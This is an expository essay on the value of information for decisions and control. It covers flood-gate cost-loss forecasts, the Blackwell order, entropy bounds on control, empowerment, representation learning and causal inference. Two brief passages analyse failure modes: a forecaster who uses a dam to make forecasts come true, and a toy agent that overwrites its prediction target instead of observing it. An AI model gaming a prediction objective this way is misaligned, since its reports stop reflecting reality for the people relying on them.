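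0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 3.7

and the decision value of the forecast is 8 − 3.7 = 4.3.

If high water causes a loss of only 12, the town would lose 2.4 a week on average without a forecast. A warning raises the expected loss for that week to 0.68 × 12 = 8.16, which is still less than the cost of opening the gate. The town should therefore leave the gate shut with or without a warning, and the same 0.314 bits are worth nothing. If the town believed the overconfident forecaster's 99%, it would open the gate after every warning, and its average weekly cost would rise from 2.4 to nearly 2.9.

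Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Protection costs C and prevents a loss L, so it is worth paying for when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. *Valuing Predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) traces the practice of valuing weather forecasts with such yes-or-no problems to Ångström in 1919, and notes that these problems are now staples of forecast evaluation. For the town, the forecast has value only if C/L lies between 4% and 68%, the two probabilities it can give. Its value as a share of L is greatest when C/L is 20%, the base rate, because that is where the town would find it hardest to decide without a forecast.

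The model also settles the choice between the calibrated forecaster and the one who never raises a false alarm but misses more floods. Call them the frequent warner and the rare warner. They supply almost the same number of bits. If opening the gate costs 10, the town's expected weekly costs are as follows:

| Loss from high water if the gate is shut | No forecast | Frequent warner | Rare warner |
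|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 300 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The forecaster who rarely warns is the better choice when a flood does little damage, because false alarms then matter more than missed floods. Missed floods matter more when the damage is large. At a loss of 100, the forecaster who rarely warns is useless, because the chance of high water is still 10.1% without a warning and the town opens the gate anyway. At a loss of 300, the town should open the gate every week and needs neither forecaster.

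In a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, the American meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. Quality is how well the forecast corresponds to what happens, and value is the benefit people get by using it. Scores such as log-loss measure quality. A score can also summarise value, but only for a particular set of users. Suppose many towns face the same loss L, with ratios of cost to loss spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average gain from a calibrated forecast, as a share of L, is exactly half the forecast's improvement in the Brier score. The rare warner has the slightly better Brier score, so it serves these towns slightly better on average, but that average advantage does not help the town with a loss of 40.

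### The most that information can be worth

Although the bits don't determine the value of a forecast, they do limit it. Let a_s be the best action after signal s, and let V₀ be the expected utility of the best single action without any signal. Since V₀ is the best available without a signal, it is at least as large as the expected utility of taking a_s every week. Therefore

value = Σ_s P(s) Σ_y P(y|s) u(a_s,y) − V₀ ≤ Σ_s P(s) Σ_y [P(y|s) − P(y)] u(a_s,y)

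The right side measures how much the signal shifts probability between outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its utility. If all the utilities lie within a range B, the inner sum can't exceed B times the total probability that the signal moves. By Pinsker's inequality, that probability is at most the square root of half the divergence D(P(Y|s)||P(Y)), in nats. The last step is to average over the signals. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is no more than the square root of the average, and the average divergence is the mutual information. So

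value ≤ B √(I/2), with I in nats

For the town with a loss of 40, B is 40 and I is 0.218 nats, which gives a ceiling of 13.2. The actual value is 4.3. Part of the gap is there because the signals move the probability of high water by less than Pinsker's inequality allows. Most of the rest is there because an open gate costs 10 whether or not high water comes, so the changed probabilities lower the expected cost of the town's action only in the silent weeks, when it leaves the gate shut.

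The ceiling is sometimes close to the actual gain. For the gambler who bets one dollar a week, B is two dollars, the difference between winning one and losing one. With the wire that is right 55% of the time, the ceiling is 10.01 cents a week, and he makes 10 cents. So no formula using only B and I could set a noticeably lower limit for this signal.

The ceiling grows with the square root of the information, so four times the information only doubles it. A very small amount of information can still matter when the stakes are high. For someone with a million at stake, a signal of 0.01 bits could be worth up to about 59,000. Dismissing that signal as negligible would be the opposite mistake to the one in the second premise.

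The value of information has this upper limit but no positive lower limit. The town with a loss of 12 gains nothing from 0.314 bits, and Barron and Cover's investor gains nothing from a whole bit. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that a small amount of information about a possible loss is worthless to a person whose risk is too low to make insurance worth buying, because it won't change their decision. For a person who already buys insurance and can adjust the amount of cover, the information has a small positive value.

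The value of weak information therefore depends on how close the decision-maker is to choosing differently. If one option is clearly best, weak information is worth nothing. If the decision-maker can adjust an action smoothly, as with the amount of insurance or the size of Kelly's bets, the value is roughly proportional to the information. If two quite different options are almost equally good, even a little information is useful, and its value can grow with the square root of the amount. The one-dollar gambler faces such a choice, because without the wire he has no reason to prefer either team.

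### When one forecast is better for everyone

Some forecasts are better than others for every possible user. Suppose a clerk passes on the forecaster's message but changes it at random one time in ten. Anyone who hears the forecaster directly could add the same noise themselves, so nobody has a reason to prefer the clerk's version. Statisticians call the clerk's version a garbling of the original.

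The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for the case where only two states of the world are possible, such as high water and no high water. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a more general proof and credited earlier proofs for the finite case to Sherman and Stein. The resulting ranking of signals is now called the Blackwell order.

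Neither of the town's two forecasters ranks above the other in this order. Dropping some of the frequent warner's warnings at random can't remove all the false alarms without removing the correct warnings too. The town could match the frequent warner's 17 correct warnings only by adding warnings at random in two-thirds of the rare warner's silent weeks, which would produce about 53 false alarms instead of the frequent warner's eight. Since neither forecaster is a garbling of the other, Blackwell's theorem implies that each must be better for somebody, as the table of costs shows.

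QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent test, which makes it clearer why counting bits isn't enough to rank signals. One signal ranks at least as high as another if it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one of these measures, so a higher-ranked signal always carries at least as many bits. But a signal can carry more bits than another without ranking higher, because it may reduce uncertainty less by some other measure.

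Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, and someone has to say whether it is in state 4, with both kinds of mistake equally bad. With no signal, they should say no, and they will be right 75% of the time. A one-bit signal tells them whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. If it is in the first pair, they can say no with certainty, but if it is in the second, they can only guess. They are still right 75% of the time, so the signal has no value for this decision. A signal that shows only whether the state is 4 carries less information, 0.811 bits, but makes them right every time. The one-bit signal would do the same if the question were whether the state is either 1 or 2.

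Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example in which the signal with more information is less useful. An agent chooses between two actions. One yields 1 in state 1, the other yields 1 in state 2, and neither yields anything in state 0. A signal with 0.656 bits of information about the state gives the agent an expected payoff of 3/8, the same as with no signal. A different signal with only 0.311 bits raises the payoff to 1/2. Much of the first signal's information is about state 0, where the agent's choice makes no difference. Rauh and colleagues also prove that one signal can carry at least as many bits as another, whatever the probabilities of the states, and still be less useful for some decision.

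This weakens any argument that begins with "the best forecaster". Unless the Blackwell order ranks one forecast above its rivals, somebody has to specify whose decision the forecast is for and how bad each kind of mistake would be before calling any forecaster the best. Millner and Heyen note that the Blackwell order fails to rank even very simple cases.

### How far ahead it pays to see

The value of a forecast also depends on when it arrives. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Millner and Heyen quote an anecdote in which his colleagues found that their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the Commanding General knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

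Millner and Heyen think the general's mistake is common. People see that the distant future is uncertain and conclude that they need better long-range forecasts, overlooking that newer forecasts will arrive as that future gets closer. The head of a disaster relief organisation who hears on Sunday that a hurricane may land on Friday can make rough plans and change them on Monday and Tuesday. Her only loss from not knowing the landing place on Sunday is the extra cost of changing her plans later.

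In their model, a decision-maker chooses a position in each period and loses half the squared distance between it and the best position for that period. The decision-maker also loses α/2 times the square of any change in position, so one big move loses more than several small ones. Each period brings new forecasts for all future periods. The best policy is to choose a weighted average of the old position and the expected best positions for the present and each future period. If α is 1, moving by one unit causes the same loss as being one unit out of place for a period. If the decision-maker also discounts each later period by 5%, their formula gives a weight of 39% to the old position, 39% to the present period, 14% to the next and 5% to the one after that.

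Distant forecasts therefore have little effect on a flexible decision-maker. Raising α makes them more important, but the most valuable lead time is often still only one or two periods. Good short-range forecasts also reduce the value of long-range ones by partly replacing them.

Millner and Heyen applied the model to forecasts of the paths of Atlantic hurricanes. Between 1970 and 2015, these forecasts improved at every lead time, and errors fell most at long lead times. But for decision-makers with α of 1 or less, much of the increase in value came from the smaller improvements in short-range forecasts. Improvements beyond 48 hours became important only with α above about 4, when changing plans is very expensive. Even then, the large improvements beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the increase in value.

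These results apply only to decisions that can be revised later. For a farmer choosing a crop for the season or a town deciding where to build a bridge, a better forecast next month will come too late. The model also treats a mistake of a given size as equally bad in all conditions, which is unrealistic for hurricanes. It also assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't affect what is being forecast. Millner and Heyen consider this assumption reasonable for a place adapting to climate change, but not for the world deciding how much to reduce its emissions.

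## How much control information makes possible

So far the town's gate has worked perfectly. Opening it costs 10 and prevents the whole loss of 40, which makes the forecast worth 4.3 a week. Now let silt build up until the gate prevents only half the loss. After a warning, opening it costs 10 plus an expected loss of 0.68 × 20 = 13.6, or 23.6 in all. That is still less than the 27.2 the town can expect to lose if it leaves the gate shut. The average weekly cost becomes

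0.25 × 23.6 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 7.1

Without a forecast it would be 8, so the forecast is now worth 0.9. If the chain between the winch and the gate breaks, the forecast is worth nothing. The forecaster's skill is the same in all three cases.

| Share of the loss that the gate prevents | Value of the present forecast (0.314 bits) | Value of a perfect forecast (0.722 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.3 | 6.0 |
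| 75% | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| None (broken chain) | 0 | 0 |

With the half-silted gate, a perfect forecaster would lower the weekly cost from 7.1 to 6.0. Dredging the gate and keeping the present forecaster would lower it to 3.7, so the town should dredge if both improvements are equally expensive.

This gate affects only the damage, but many controllers change what they observe. A thermostat changes the temperature it measures, and a helmsman changes the heading he reads. Information theory sets an exact limit on how much information can help such controllers.

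### At most one bit for one bit

The limit first appeared in a short paper in 2000, and Touchette and Lloyd give a fuller proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They measure control by entropy. A system starts in an uncertain state X, a controller takes an action A, and the system ends in a state X′. Control is good in this sense if it leaves little uncertainty about X′, as a thermostat leaves little uncertainty about a room's temperature.

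A *blind* policy chooses its action without regard to the state. Engineers call this open-loop control, and a handbrake is an example. A *sighted* policy lets the action depend on the state, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control. The theorem holds for both:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δ_blind + I(X;A)

Here Δ_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the information the action carries about the state, which is how much an onlooker who saw only the controller's actions would learn about X on average.

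The proof takes one action at a time. Collect all the occasions on which a sighted policy takes some action a. The starting states on those occasions have the distribution P(x|a), and the system then behaves exactly as it would under a blind policy that always takes a. No blind policy can remove more than Δ_blind from any starting distribution, so

H(X′|A=a) ≥ H(X|A=a) − Δ_blind

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − Δ_blind. Anyone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A). Therefore

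H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + Δ_blind

and H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A).

A simple example is a lamp that is on or off with equal probability, and a controller who can either press a button to switch it or leave it alone. A controller who can't see the lamp can't reduce the uncertainty at all, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off whether or not the button is pressed. A controller who sees the lamp can press the button only when it is on, so the lamp always ends up off, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the controller's view is right only 90% of the time, the action carries 0.531 bits of information about the lamp, the same amount Kelly's gambler got from his wire. The lamp then ends up off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy, so the entropy removed is also 0.531 bits.

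If the lamp also has a master switch that always turns it off, the controller can remove the whole bit blind. A certain outcome is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone knew anything. The theorem supports an inference about information only when a controller does better than every blind policy could:

I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(X′) − Δ_blind

The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby reached a related conclusion in 1970 with their "good regulator theorem", which is often quoted as showing that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. The theorem covers only the best possible regulators, and by "model" it means little more than a rule that assigns one response to each state. If the same response is best in every state, a rule that always gives that response counts as a model. The entropy theorem also applies to mediocre controllers, and it quantifies how much control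 information makes possible.

### A guessing game

The bound is often far from what a controller achieves. For example, in one game, a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing can enter 11111 every time. This turns 11111 into 00000 on the rare occasions when it comes up, so 00000 appears with probability 2/32 and 30 other strings with probability 1/32 each. The output entropy is

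(2/32) log₂ 16 + 30 × (1/32) log₂ 32 = 4.94 bits

which is barely below the original five. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones. Two different strings now become 00000, and the entropy falls to 4.85 bits. The same method works for any number of visible bits:

| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction | Limit set by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
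| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limit starts at one bit because Δ_blind allows any starting distribution. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who entered 11111 would remove one bit.

Seeing five bits removes 2.83 more bits of entropy than seeing four, because the first four are of little use until the fifth completes the match. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not how much each additional bit contributes.

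An onlooker who knew only that the output entropy had fallen by 2.17 bits, to 2.83, could infer that the player saw at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits. The player actually saw four. The onlooker could get a tighter bound by having the computer use only the 16 strings that end in 1. The same player would then match every time and remove all four bits of entropy, which would prove that the player saw at least three bits.

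One bit of information adds at most one bit of control when the sighted policy is compared with the best blind result from any starting point. If both policies had to start from the same point, the theorem would be false. Suppose the game is harsher, so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer chooses between just two strings with equal probability. One bit tells the player which string it is, and the output is then certain. A player without that bit guesses wrong half the time and leaves an entropy of 1 + ½ log₂ 31 = 3.48 bits, so from this starting point the bit makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The best blind result from any starting point is no change in entropy, which occurs when the string is already known. The sighted player reduces entropy by one bit, which is one bit better than that result and the most the theorem allows.

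### Information a controller wastes

Under the inequality, exceptional control requires information, but information does not guarantee control. For example, a player of the original game who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each will never match the computer's string, and so does slightly worse than a player who sees nothing and always enters 11111. The first player's action carries all five bits of information about the state, since anyone could recover the string by flipping the bits back, but the output still has five bits of entropy.

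Touchette and Lloyd describe a natural way to waste information. A controller measures how far a room is from its target temperature and corrects by the full reading. Suppose the room's error and the thermometer's error are normally distributed, with variances P and N. The correction replaces the room's error with the thermometer's. If P and N are equal, the room's temperature is as uncertain as it was before, even though the reading carried half a bit of information. If N is larger than P, the correction makes the temperature more uncertain.

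The controller should correct by only a fraction P/(P+N) of the reading, where P is the variance of the room's error and N is the variance of the thermometer's noise. When the two are equal, it makes half the correction and halves the variance of the room's error. This removes half a bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. The policy of correcting by the full reading fails for much the same reason as the town that acts on a forecaster's 99% as if it were accurate.

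Some uncertainty about the result remains however well a controller observes the starting state. If a lamp's switch ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, however carefully someone sets it, 0.469 bits of entropy remain. Touchette and Lloyd call this the control loss, the uncertainty about the result once both the starting state and the action are known.

Other systems constantly generate new uncertainty, so a controller needs a steady supply of information just to keep them where they are. Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each value x is followed by r·x(1 − x). With r = 3.7825, a system placed exactly at 0.7355 would stay there, but each step multiplies a small deviation by about 1.78. To stop deviations from growing, a controller needs at least log₂ 1.78 ≈ 0.83 bits of new information per step. In their simulation, small adjustments to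 r held the system near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150, and the chaotic motion returned as soon as the adjustments stopped. In *On the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) derive a similar limit for noisy systems, a lower bound on the rate of information a controller needs to reach a target steady state. They consider living organisms as well as machines.

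### Steering towards a goal

A controller can reduce entropy without producing a good outcome. If the town's river flooded every week, there would be no uncertainty about floods, and a controller that caused this would get a perfect score on a measure based on entropy. Researchers have therefore looked for versions of the theorem that account for which outcome a controller is meant to produce. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), Delvenne and Sandberg suggested in 2013 how to extend the result to more general cost functions.

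An extension from August 2026 defines a policy's loss as the KL divergence D(goal || actual outcomes), averaged over the starting states. The goal distribution gives the probability that each outcome should have. The loss is zero if the policy produces this distribution from every starting state.

For a policy with zero loss, the argument is short. Construct a blurred copy of the policy, which takes each action equally often overall but ignores the state. The average divergence between the original's choice of action in each state and the blurred copy's is exactly I(X;A). Actions then lead to outcomes, and a divergence can't grow when both distributions go through the same process. The outcomes of the two policies therefore differ by an average divergence of at most I(X;A). Since the original policy's outcomes match the goal, that divergence is simply the blurred copy's loss. The blurred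 copy is blind, so

loss of the best blind policy ≤ I(X;A)

Suppose someone has an errand to run in a place where it rains on half of all days. She can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and her goal is to be out with the right equipment for the weather. A blind policy can do no better than toss a coin for the umbrella. In either weather it has a 50% chance of being right, so its loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If she goes out with the right equipment every day, her choices must carry at least one bit of information about the weather, which is all the information there is about whether it will rain.

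The original theorem can't show that she looked out of the window, however well she does with the umbrella. Staying at home is a blind policy, and its result is certain because the errand never gets done. It therefore removes the whole bit of entropy, so Δ_blind is already one bit.

The simple rule that reducing loss by a given number of bits requires at least that many bits of information is false for imperfect policies. If she is suitably equipped on 99% of days in either weather, her loss is 0.014 bits, which is 0.986 bits below the blind policy's, but her choices carry only 0.919 bits of information about the weather. The general version of the extension therefore adds a correction term to the right-hand side, which is zero for a perfect policy.

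The goal distribution can also have high entropy, which counts as failure in the original theorem. A poker player who always raises with a certain hand is easy to exploit, so good play means mixing raises, calls and folds in the right proportions.

Expected utility would be the most natural measure, but simply substituting it for entropy makes the theorem useless. The blind term allows any starting distribution, including the most favourable state with the ideal action already chosen, and information cannot improve on that. The ceiling B√(I/2) on the value of a forecast is more helpful because it compares policies from the same start. It still holds when actions change the state, as long as the utility of each action in each state includes the action's effects.

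### Fifty bits that unlock a million

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked what sounds like the same question, whether a system that observes some number of extra bits can perform at most that many extra bits of optimization. He defined bits of optimization by imagining that someone gives the system a random goal and lets it act. The number of bits is how much an observer could then learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

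In simple cases, one bit of information seems to make one bit of control possible. Suppose an outcome is 0 if a random bit and the system's action are equal, and 1 if they differ. If the system can't see the random bit, the outcome is 50/50 whatever it does. If it can see the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation has added one bit of optimization.

But the general claim is false. A counterexample is a device that takes a 50-bit password and a million-bit message, then outputs the message if the password is right and a blank if it is wrong. Someone who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so they convey about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. Someone who knows the password can convey the full million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimization, and a longer message would increase the difference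 without limit.

This doesn't contradict the entropy theorem, which limits how far a controller can narrow the range of outcomes, because Wentworth's measure counts the outcomes a controller can choose between. On the lock, typing nonsense produces a blank almost every time. Judged by entropy, this is excellent control that needs no information, since the outcome is nearly certain. But it achieves practically nothing by Wentworth's measure, because no one can tell from the blank what the person at the keyboard wanted.

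A little knowledge can sometimes give a lot of control, as it does in this example and when a thief steals a bank password. But the device could already send a million bits, and somebody had built it to respond to those particular 50 bits. Fifty bits about next month's weather have no such effect unless a machine or an institution does something different for each forecast.

### Influence without knowledge

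Wentworth's measure is similar to empowerment, which is how many bits of a later state an agent's actions can determine. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a way for an agent to measure its control over its surroundings.

The calculation takes the starting state as given. On the lock, the starting state includes the password. With that fixed, some sequence of keystrokes leads to each of the million-bit messages, so the empowerment is about a million bits even for a person who doesn't know which keystrokes to use. Control theory's usual definition of a controllable system also requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists for each starting state. Csaky proves that if two states are both possible as far as the agent knows, and no single sequence of actions reaches the target from both, the agent can't guarantee reaching it.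 To have usable control, the agent must either find out which state it is in or have an action that works in both, like the lamp's master switch.

This result comes from *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft by a single author who discloses that he used a language model to help formulate the theorems and draft the proofs. However, the main examples are simple enough to check by hand. They include an agent with perfect knowledge and no influence, an agent with influence and no knowledge, and an agent that sets the target of its prediction to a fixed value and remembers doing so. This last agent predicts the target perfectly but knows nothing about the original state.

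If the town's forecaster gained control of a dam upstream and used it to flood the town every week, forecasts of 100% would have a log-loss of zero. They would also contain no predictive information, because the base rate would be 100% too and the outcome would have no entropy left to remove. But the forecaster could still score well in bits by tossing a coin each week, announcing "flood" or "no flood" accordingly, and using the dam to make the forecast come true. These forecasts would carry a full bit a week, more than three times the honest forecaster's 0.314 bits, even if the forecaster never observed the weather. Such a record is evidence of control over the river rather than insight into the weather.

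Csaky also worked through small exact examples in which an agent needs to find out a hidden four-bit state. An agent that maximized empowerment chose to control an irrelevant eight-bit display and had only a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing the state. When the objective was only to predict a final target, overwriting the target scored as well as inspecting the hidden state, so the agent could do that instead. An agent that looked only one step ahead for information had no incentive to walk to the sensor, because the walk itself revealed nothing. Csaky's proposed objective succeeded every time, but he designed the examples to expose the failures of the other objectives, so they show only that these failures are possible.

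Prediction and influence can even compete for the same capacity. The draft shows that if an agent and its environment interact only through a channel that carries b bits, the information flowing in to guide actions and the influence flowing out total at most b bits. An operator with a slow radio link to a remote weather station, for instance, has to divide the link's capacity between readings and commands.

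### The eclipse

Nottingham claims that confident forecasters should know how to change what they forecast. Eclipses are a good test of this claim because few events can be forecast with more confidence.

Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after about 18 years and 11 days, and used such cycles to predict when lunar eclipses could happen. They relied on good records and had no physical account of what moves the Moon. People can therefore predict something confidently without knowing what drives it.

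Modern astronomers know what causes an eclipse. They can use Newton's mechanics to calculate what would have to change to alter one, and by how much. To delay an eclipse by 100 seconds, with a year's notice, somebody would have to change the Moon's speed along its orbit by about a millimetre per second. Nobody can do this, because the Moon is so massive that the push required equals that of more than ten billion first stages of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

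The same mechanics gives people control over smaller objects. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. Astronomers can predict the Moon's path at least as well as they could predict that of Dimorphos, but the Moon is too large for any available spacecraft to shift its orbit noticeably.

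Nottingham's argument is partly right. People can use a model of how a system works to find out where to push, which they can't do with a table of past eclipses. But they may also find that the push needed is discouragingly large. Eclipse forecasts are still useful because people can change other things in response. They can travel to where the sky will go dark, or arrange for extra electricity while solar panels are in shadow.

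### The wrong bits

A model can contain plenty of information about the future, in a place where people have effective controls, and still lack the information people need to use those controls. Suppose the town's winch develops a fault, so that each week its gears engage at random either forwards or in reverse, and a lamp shows which. To open the gate, the operator has to turn the crank clockwise if the lamp is lit and anticlockwise if it isn't. The lamp has no predictive information in this sense, because it provides no information about next week's river or next week's lamp, but the operator can't do the job without it.

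This matters for machine learning because many systems first learn a compact summary of what they observe, then learn how to act on it. Designers often train the summary to preserve some kind of mutual information. In 2021, Kate Rakelly and colleagues asked which kinds are enough to guarantee that the best policy can still be learned from the summary. To illustrate the three kinds they compared, suppose that the operator of the faulty winch turns the crank at random during training and that a camera records the river, the lamp and the gate.

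One objective is to preserve the information in the present state about the next state. This keeps information about the river's level, which tends to persist from week to week. It can lose information about whether the lamp is lit, because when the gate is cranked at random, it is equally likely to end up open either way.

Another objective is to keep whatever helps infer which action was taken, given the states before and after it. The lamp is then essential, because it shows which way the operator must have turned the crank to leave the gate in its new position. The river's level doesn't help with that inference, so the summary can drop it, in which case the operator would know how to open the gate but not when to open it.

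Only one of the three objectives keeps both. It preserves the information that the present state and the action *together* carry about the next state. Rakelly and colleagues proved that this objective is sufficient for control and that the other two can fail.

Such a guarantee can cover only rewards that leave a trace in later states. If the camera shows the river and the lamp but not the gate, the result of turning the crank never appears in later pictures, so the lamp doesn't help predict anything, even when the action is known.

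Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a situation of this kind. Small neural networks were given 12-by-12-pixel images in which a corner patch showed a single bit over a background that changed predictably. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the bit, and the bit's next value was a fair coin toss that the agent couldn't influence. The networks were trained as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting its own internal summary of the next image rather than the pixels. This design is meant to ignore unpredictable detail, which is normally an advantage because most such detail is irrelevant.

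After training, Pendharkar tested whether a simple classifier could read the bit from each network's summary. With the plain predictive objective, the classifier was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Three variants that also used the agent's actions scored 52%. Adding a reward signal raised the score to 100% and the estimated mutual information from zero to the full bit. A network trained to reproduce every pixel also kept the bit, along with all the irrelevant detail.

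The networks had room for the bit. Their summaries retained a rich description of the background, and enlarging the summary from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the plain version's score only from 51% to 56%. Labelling only 2% of the training steps with their rewards was enough for a score of 77%. In a related environment, Pendharkar made the bit gradually more predictable without changing its importance for the reward, and the predictive network began to retain it, which shows that the network had been selecting for predictability.

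The results come from three training runs per setting. In a second environment, two of the variants that used actions did somewhat better than chance, at about 60%, with large differences between runs. Pendharkar built these small artificial worlds to show that the failure can occur, and does not claim to know how often it occurs in natural data. But the same mechanism is easy to recognise in the town, where ignoring the lamp doesn't lower a model's score for forecasting the river. Even with a perfect score, the operator would have no warning that the model can't be used to choose which way to turn the crank.

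## Predicting from observation and predicting the effect of an act

The argument's third premise is that the policy using a model's information will achieve what the information seems to make possible. This premise can be false because models learn from records of what people did, and people usually had reasons for doing it.

Suppose the town has an older gate. If it is shut, high water always does damage, and opening it halves the chance of damage. Low water never does any. For many years an operator looked at the river each week and decided what to do. He opened the gate in 90% of high-water weeks and, to be on the safe side, in 10% of the others. In his log he recorded whether he had opened the gate and whether there was damage, but not the height of the water. A typical hundred weeks went like this:

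| | Weeks | Weeks with damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High water, gate open | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| High water, gate shut | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Low water, gate open | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Low water, gate shut | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| All weeks with the gate open | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| All weeks with the gate shut | 74 | 2 | 2.7% |

The town has only the last two rows, so a model that learns from the log will predict much less damage when the gate is shut than when it is open. If the town therefore welds the gate shut, damage will occur in 20 weeks out of 100, compared with 11 under the operator and 10 if the gate were opened every week. If opening the gate costs 10 and damage costs 40, the town will expect to lose 1.1 a week but will lose 8, up from 7 under the operator.

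The model describes the log correctly. High water caused the damage and also made the operator open the gate, so an open gate is a sign of damage even though it prevents some. Statisticians therefore distinguish P(Y | a), the distribution of outcomes in the weeks when someone happened to take action a, from P(Y | do(a)), the distribution if someone imposes a whatever the circumstances. Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation in the 1990s. With w for the water level,

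P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a,w) P(w | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a,w) P(w)

The two predictions differ only in the weight they give to a high river. The river was high in 69% of the weeks when the operator opened the gate, and half of 69% is about 35%. Forcing the gate open does not affect the river, which will still be high in 20% of weeks, and half of 20% is 10%.

The gate record carries 0.125 bits of information about damage. If the operator had decided whether to open the gate by tossing a coin each week instead of looking at the river, the record would have carried only 0.014 bits, but an open gate would have been associated with less damage. A town that chose between these two records by their predictive information would pick the first, which is misleading about the effect of opening the gate.

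Those 0.125 bits are still useful to some people. An insurer who reads the log each evening to decide how many loss adjusters to send should rely on the 35% and the 2.7%, because she won't operate the gate.

### When records show what an action does

The effect of an action can sometimes be learned from records. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) set out the usual conditions for this in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The most demanding is that nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. The town could meet this condition if it found a record of the river's height. In high-water weeks, damage followed 50% of the time with the gate open and 100% with it shut. Weighting these figures by how often the river is high gives the correct overall rates of 10% with the gate open and 20% with it shut.

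Another condition is overlap, which means that people sometimes took each action in every kind of circumstance. The operator left the gate shut in only two high-water weeks out of a hundred, so the town would need a long record to estimate the 100% accurately. If he had opened it every time, the record would contain no such weeks, and the river heights wouldn't help. If a town strictly follows any rule for choosing its actions, its future records will lack overlap.

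The recorded actions must also be the same as those now being considered, and one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. The old figures don't apply if "open" in the log meant half open and a new motor opens the gate fully, or if a village upstream has since started using its own gate.

Adjusting for more variables can hide the effect of an act. Suppose the town also measures how deep the water gets in the market square, and that damage depends only on this depth. If the town compares weeks with the same depth, the gate will seem to make no difference to the damage, because the gate works by reducing the depth. The town has to know something about causes before it can choose which variables to adjust for.

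The town also cannot tell from the log whether a cause went unrecorded. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge influenced by a defendant's demeanour, which no database contains. Choosing the action by coin toss solves the problem, because nothing else can then influence the choice. But the town might reasonably refuse to leave the gate shut at high water for the sake of an experiment.

A longer log of the same kind would not help much. In 9% of weeks, the gate was open and damage occurred. In the 74% of weeks when the gate was shut, the log doesn't show what would have happened if it had been open. Based on the log alone, damage could therefore occur in anywhere from 9% to 83% of weeks if the gate were always open, and in 2% to 28% if it were always shut. More entries would make the 35% and 2.7% figures more accurate, but they would not narrow these ranges.

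The same problem arises in pricing. Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, imagine a university shop that buys hoodies for $19 and has sold them at $20 on some days and $28 on others. Its plentiful records show average sales of 1.11 a day at $20 and 0.11 at $28. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, build different models of demand that fit these records exactly. In Alice's model, the price was unrelated to the kind of day, so charging $20 makes a daily profit of $1.11 and charging $28 makes $1.00. In Bob's model, the shop tended to charge $20 on days when customers were more willing to pay $28, so charging $28 every day would make $1.36 a day and charging $20 would make $1.07. More records of the same kind would fit both models equally well.

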